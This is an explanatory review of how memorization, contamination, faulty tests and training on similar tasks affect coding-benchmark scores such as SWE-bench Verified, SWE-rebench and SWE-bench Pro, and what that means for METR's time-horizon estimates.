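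Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, compared what models know about SWE-bench tasks with what they know about similar ones. They gave ten models only an issue and the name of its repository, and asked which file contained the bug. In another test, they deleted the functions that the golden patch had changed and asked models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured how many five-token sequences in the answer also occurred in the merged version. The table gives the highest-scoring model's results on each test:

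| Source of the tasks | o3 names the right file | Same, if the issue contains no file paths or imports | Claude Opus 4's overlap with the merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 35% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 29% |
| Mostly newer issues, same repositories | 59% | 50% | 18% |
| Other popular repositories | 55% | 47% | 14% |

The file test is fairly weak evidence of memorized solutions, since anyone who knows Django well could guess which file a bug is in. Annotators also selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which should make the file easier to guess. The overlap in code is harder to explain without memorization, because programmers can usually write the same function in many ways.

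Liang and colleagues also showed models the lines just before each changed piece of code and asked them to continue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed piece exactly in 12% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Opus 4, released 11 months later, did so in 32%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stayed at about 18%. Under the extreme assumption that models always solved the tasks they could partly reproduce, memorization would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon 1.4 times too long and Opus 4's 3.2 times too long, adding 1.2 doublings to the growth between them. However, a more capable model would correctly complete more of the changed pieces even without having seen them, because many are only a line or two long.

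Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring what familiarity is worth. They disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions, and rewriting code near the bug without changing what it did. A class called QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. Software translated the agent's work back into the original names, so the usual tests still applied. Scores fell for all four models:

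| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

To check whether the disguise simply makes code harder to work with, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. That is only 19 tasks, so even the same proportional loss as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks. The number of actions the agent took is better evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks.

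METR's formula for benchmarks that publish only an overall score can convert these losses into time horizons. By this rough calculation, which Chen and colleagues did not do themselves, DeepSeek's horizon falls from about an hour to 42 minutes and GPT-5.4-mini's from 13 minutes to 7. Familiarity with the tasks therefore adds between half a doubling and one doubling to these models' horizons, though larger models may have memorized more. Even if the oldest models in METR's SWE-bench comparison had memorized nothing, one doubling would explain only about a third of the extra growth behind the 70-day doubling time.

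### Private issues and newly written tasks

The simplest protection is to use code that has never been public, as METR did for the six tasks from its own repository. A single codebase yields few tasks, grading them takes the maintainers' time, and the protection ends if the owner publishes the code.

Researchers can also write new tasks and keep them private, as METR did for most of HCAST. A model can't have seen a merged fix for these tasks because none exists, and the researchers can choose each task's subject and length. However, careful preparation takes a lot of time. Maintainers spent over 6,000 hours in total on the 150 tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks despite the time they take, and cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks from their fields and trained reviewers grade the answers.

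Tasks are hard to keep secret once testing starts, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to the developer and has to trust the developer not to train on them. Withholding tasks also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults.

### Tasks newer than the model

A model cannot have learned a fix that nobody had written when its training data ended. LiveCodeBench applies this idea to programming contests by continually adding newly published problems. Contest problems are self-contained, whereas a repository task needs a working copy of the software as it was on a particular date. Two teams automated that work in 2025. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe a pipeline with these steps:

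1. **Collecting changes.** They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories.
2. **Filtering.** They kept merged changes that resolved a single issue, affected 1 to 15 files, and added or changed tests. They then separated the tests from the fix.
3. **Building the environment.** A language model read files such as the project's README and wrote installation instructions. If the installation failed, the model read the error messages and tried again. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.
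4. **Running the tests twice.** Without the fix, at least one of the new tests had to fail. With it, those tests had to pass, and tests that had passed before had to keep passing.
5. **Judging quality.** Another model, trained on the human annotations from SWE-bench Verified, predicted whether each issue was clear, how hard it was and whether its tests were fair.
6. **Refreshing.** The team repeats the process on new pull requests and compares each task's date with each model's release date.

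Few pull requests get through:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests linked to issues | about 450,000 |
| After filtering | about 153,400 |
| Tests confirm the fix | 21,336 |
| Selected for the first benchmark | 294 |

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-bench-Live, a similarly built benchmark whose first release has 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. An agent sets up the software by trial and error. Old code often breaks with new versions of the packages it depends on, so the agent can install only versions that existed when the code was written. The researchers run the tests several times and drop tasks with inconsistent results. Automation saves a lot of labor. Zhang and colleagues report that the hand-built Multi-SWE-bench took 68 annotators about a year to produce 1,632 tasks.

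The weak point is quality control. Badertdinov and colleagues' model was 67% accurate at judging whether tests were fair, while always choosing the more common answer would have been 56% accurate. By February 2026, some SWE-rebench tasks gave agents the names of functions that the tests call, which removes one common kind of unfair test (SWE-rebench, 2026).

An agent with web access can look up the fix for even a recent task, because the maintainers have already merged it. SWE-rebench therefore turns off web search in two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. A third, Junie, has no such setting, so the team checked its runs by hand.

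*SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder version of this problem. In one of its tasks, an agent searches a project's history for the change that introduced a bug, so the researchers could not delete the history. Instead, they cut it off at a date based on the bug report, restricted network access, and scanned the files for later material. People also reviewed all 1,661 cases for indirect hints, which would be expensive to repeat every month.

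### Comparing scores before and after a cutoff

Dated tasks also offer a test for contamination, because a model that relies on memory should do worse on tasks from after its training cutoff. Suppose a new model's training data end in June. It solves 60% of 100 tasks from before June and 45% of 100 later ones. An older model, whose training data end before the earliest task, serves as a control:

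| | Tasks from before June | Tasks from after June |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 60% | 45% |
| Older model | 40% | 30% |

The older model cannot have seen any of the fixes, so its 10-point drop suggests that the later tasks are harder. Memory could then explain only the remaining five points of the new model's drop. With 100 tasks in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about seven points, so these results would not establish contamination.

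Badertdinov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 31.1% of tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% of those from March and April. It was the only one of 13 models with a noticeable drop, but each group had only about 100 tasks, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both benchmarks. It solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live, and they suspect that agents have become overfitted to the older benchmark. Most of their other results point to harder tasks:

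- The success rate stayed fairly stable for issues from early 2024 to early 2025, although the model came out in February 2025 and cannot have seen the latest fixes.
- The agent solved 23% of the issues from SWE-bench's own repositories and 19% of the others, so familiarity with the repositories explains little of the gap.
- The merged fixes average 103 lines, compared with about 17 in METR's maintainer study. When a fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, the agent solved 48% of the tasks.

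These results do not show that SWE-bench Verified is free of contamination, because its solutions have circulated much more widely than an ordinary project's fixes. Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative, since harder tasks should affect both. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 35.2% in its December 2024 version to 39.7% in its March 2025 version. On SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025, the two versions scored 21.9% and 21.3%. Rising contamination or narrow training would produce this pattern, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

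Models have improved a great deal on fresh tasks. GPT-4.1 had the highest score in Badertdinov and colleagues' comparison, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of that month's tasks. The two results don't give a reliable growth rate, because the early comparison left out Anthropic's models and the team later loosened the agents' limits. But the rise is too large for memorizing old solutions to be the main cause of progress on this kind of work.

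### Restricted code and faulty tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a benchmark that relies on licenses instead of dates to limit contamination. Its public tasks come from repositories with copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The benchmark's makers expect this to deter companies from training commercial models on the code. They also bought private code from startups. People check every task and add to its description where necessary.

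Buying code costs money, and a license cannot keep public code out of a training set. OpenAI's February 2026 probes found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI therefore recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and others were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. Some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior.

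The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%, so faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as METR usually finds, the rise is equivalent to more than four doublings of the time horizon, or one every two months. That is nearly twice the pace of METR's recent trend. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from lenient tests, training on similar tasks or real improvement.

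Keeping a task away from models does not make it fair. As OpenAI points out, developers write issues and tests to work with each other, often after long discussions. Their tests check one particular change and may reject other good solutions. Any pipeline that takes its tests from pull requests has this problem, even when the tasks are recent.

### What freshness costs

Using only recent tasks makes the sample small. SWE-rebench's February 2026 set has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6's score a standard error of 0.66 points, but that covers only variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. Choosing a different 57 tasks would add an error of about six points, more than the gap between first and tenth place. Pooling several months would reduce the error, but the older tasks would predate some of the models.

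Outside replication is also difficult. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves, which keeps the conditions equal but requires others to trust the results. Publishing the tasks lets others repeat the tests, but it also lets developers train their next models on those tasks. Researchers who want to compare models released years apart on the same tasks must either keep the tasks secret or accept that the newer models may have seen them.

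Timing people again is the most labor-intensive part of updating a task set used to measure time horizons. If SWE-rebench's monthly tasks took an hour each and four people attempted every one, a year of updates would take about 2,700 hours of human work, more than METR spent on all the timed attempts in its original paper. SWE-rebench instead has a model predict whether a task would take more than an hour, which it gets right 81% of the time. These predictions are useful for sorting tasks but far too coarse for estimating a time horizon.

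### Training on similar tasks

Secret tasks can still be predictable. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, notes that METR's HCAST paper describes the subject of every task. The best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Many of these were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. A developer could buy or generate similar problems and train on them without seeing METR's tasks.

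Two more successes among 14 tasks raise the success rate by 14 percentage points. If these tasks alone determined the horizon, going from 43% to 57% would nearly double it. METR's curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the effect. Developers may train for METR's tasks by accident, because they want models that are good at programming and security anyway. The post does not accuse any developer of cheating.

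The author also suspects that gaps in training can lower a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but none of the six that took two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Anthropic may have avoided training it on such contests for safety reasons. The post offers no direct evidence for this, and six tasks are too few to distinguish a gap in training from ordinary difficulty.

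One of the METR paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of their list of reasons why people overrate time horizons. METR has since added more long tasks, which makes individual results less important, but the main objection would still apply to a larger suite of the same kinds of task.

Better pipelines for building tasks may make models' familiarity with a benchmark's format a bigger problem. Badertdinov and colleagues designed their 21,000 tasks for training agents as well as testing them. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists an automatically built set called SWE-Bench++ with 11,133 tasks in 11 programming languages. A model trained on thousands of such tasks will have had plenty of practice with their format, even though it may never have seen next month's issues. Testing for this effect requires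 kinds of work that developers have not trained models for, not just new examples of familiar work.

### Which sets are in use in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified remains in use despite its faults. In spring 2026 the SWE-bench website still showed results on it by default, alongside newer sets that cover nine programming languages or include images. In May the same team released ProgramBench, in which models must write whole programs from scratch. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses 484 of its 500 tasks.

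After OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro, the November survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) still listed it, along with SWE-Lancer, among recent benchmarks for harder and longer tasks. SWE-rebench continues to add a set of tasks each month, and Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, counted 860 tasks in June. FrontierCode 2.0, from October, is another recent set.

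METR now measures time horizons on TH2. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live have newer tasks, so they can be used to check whether agents are improving on unseen issues. They cannot replace METR's suite for measuring time horizons because they have no measured human times.
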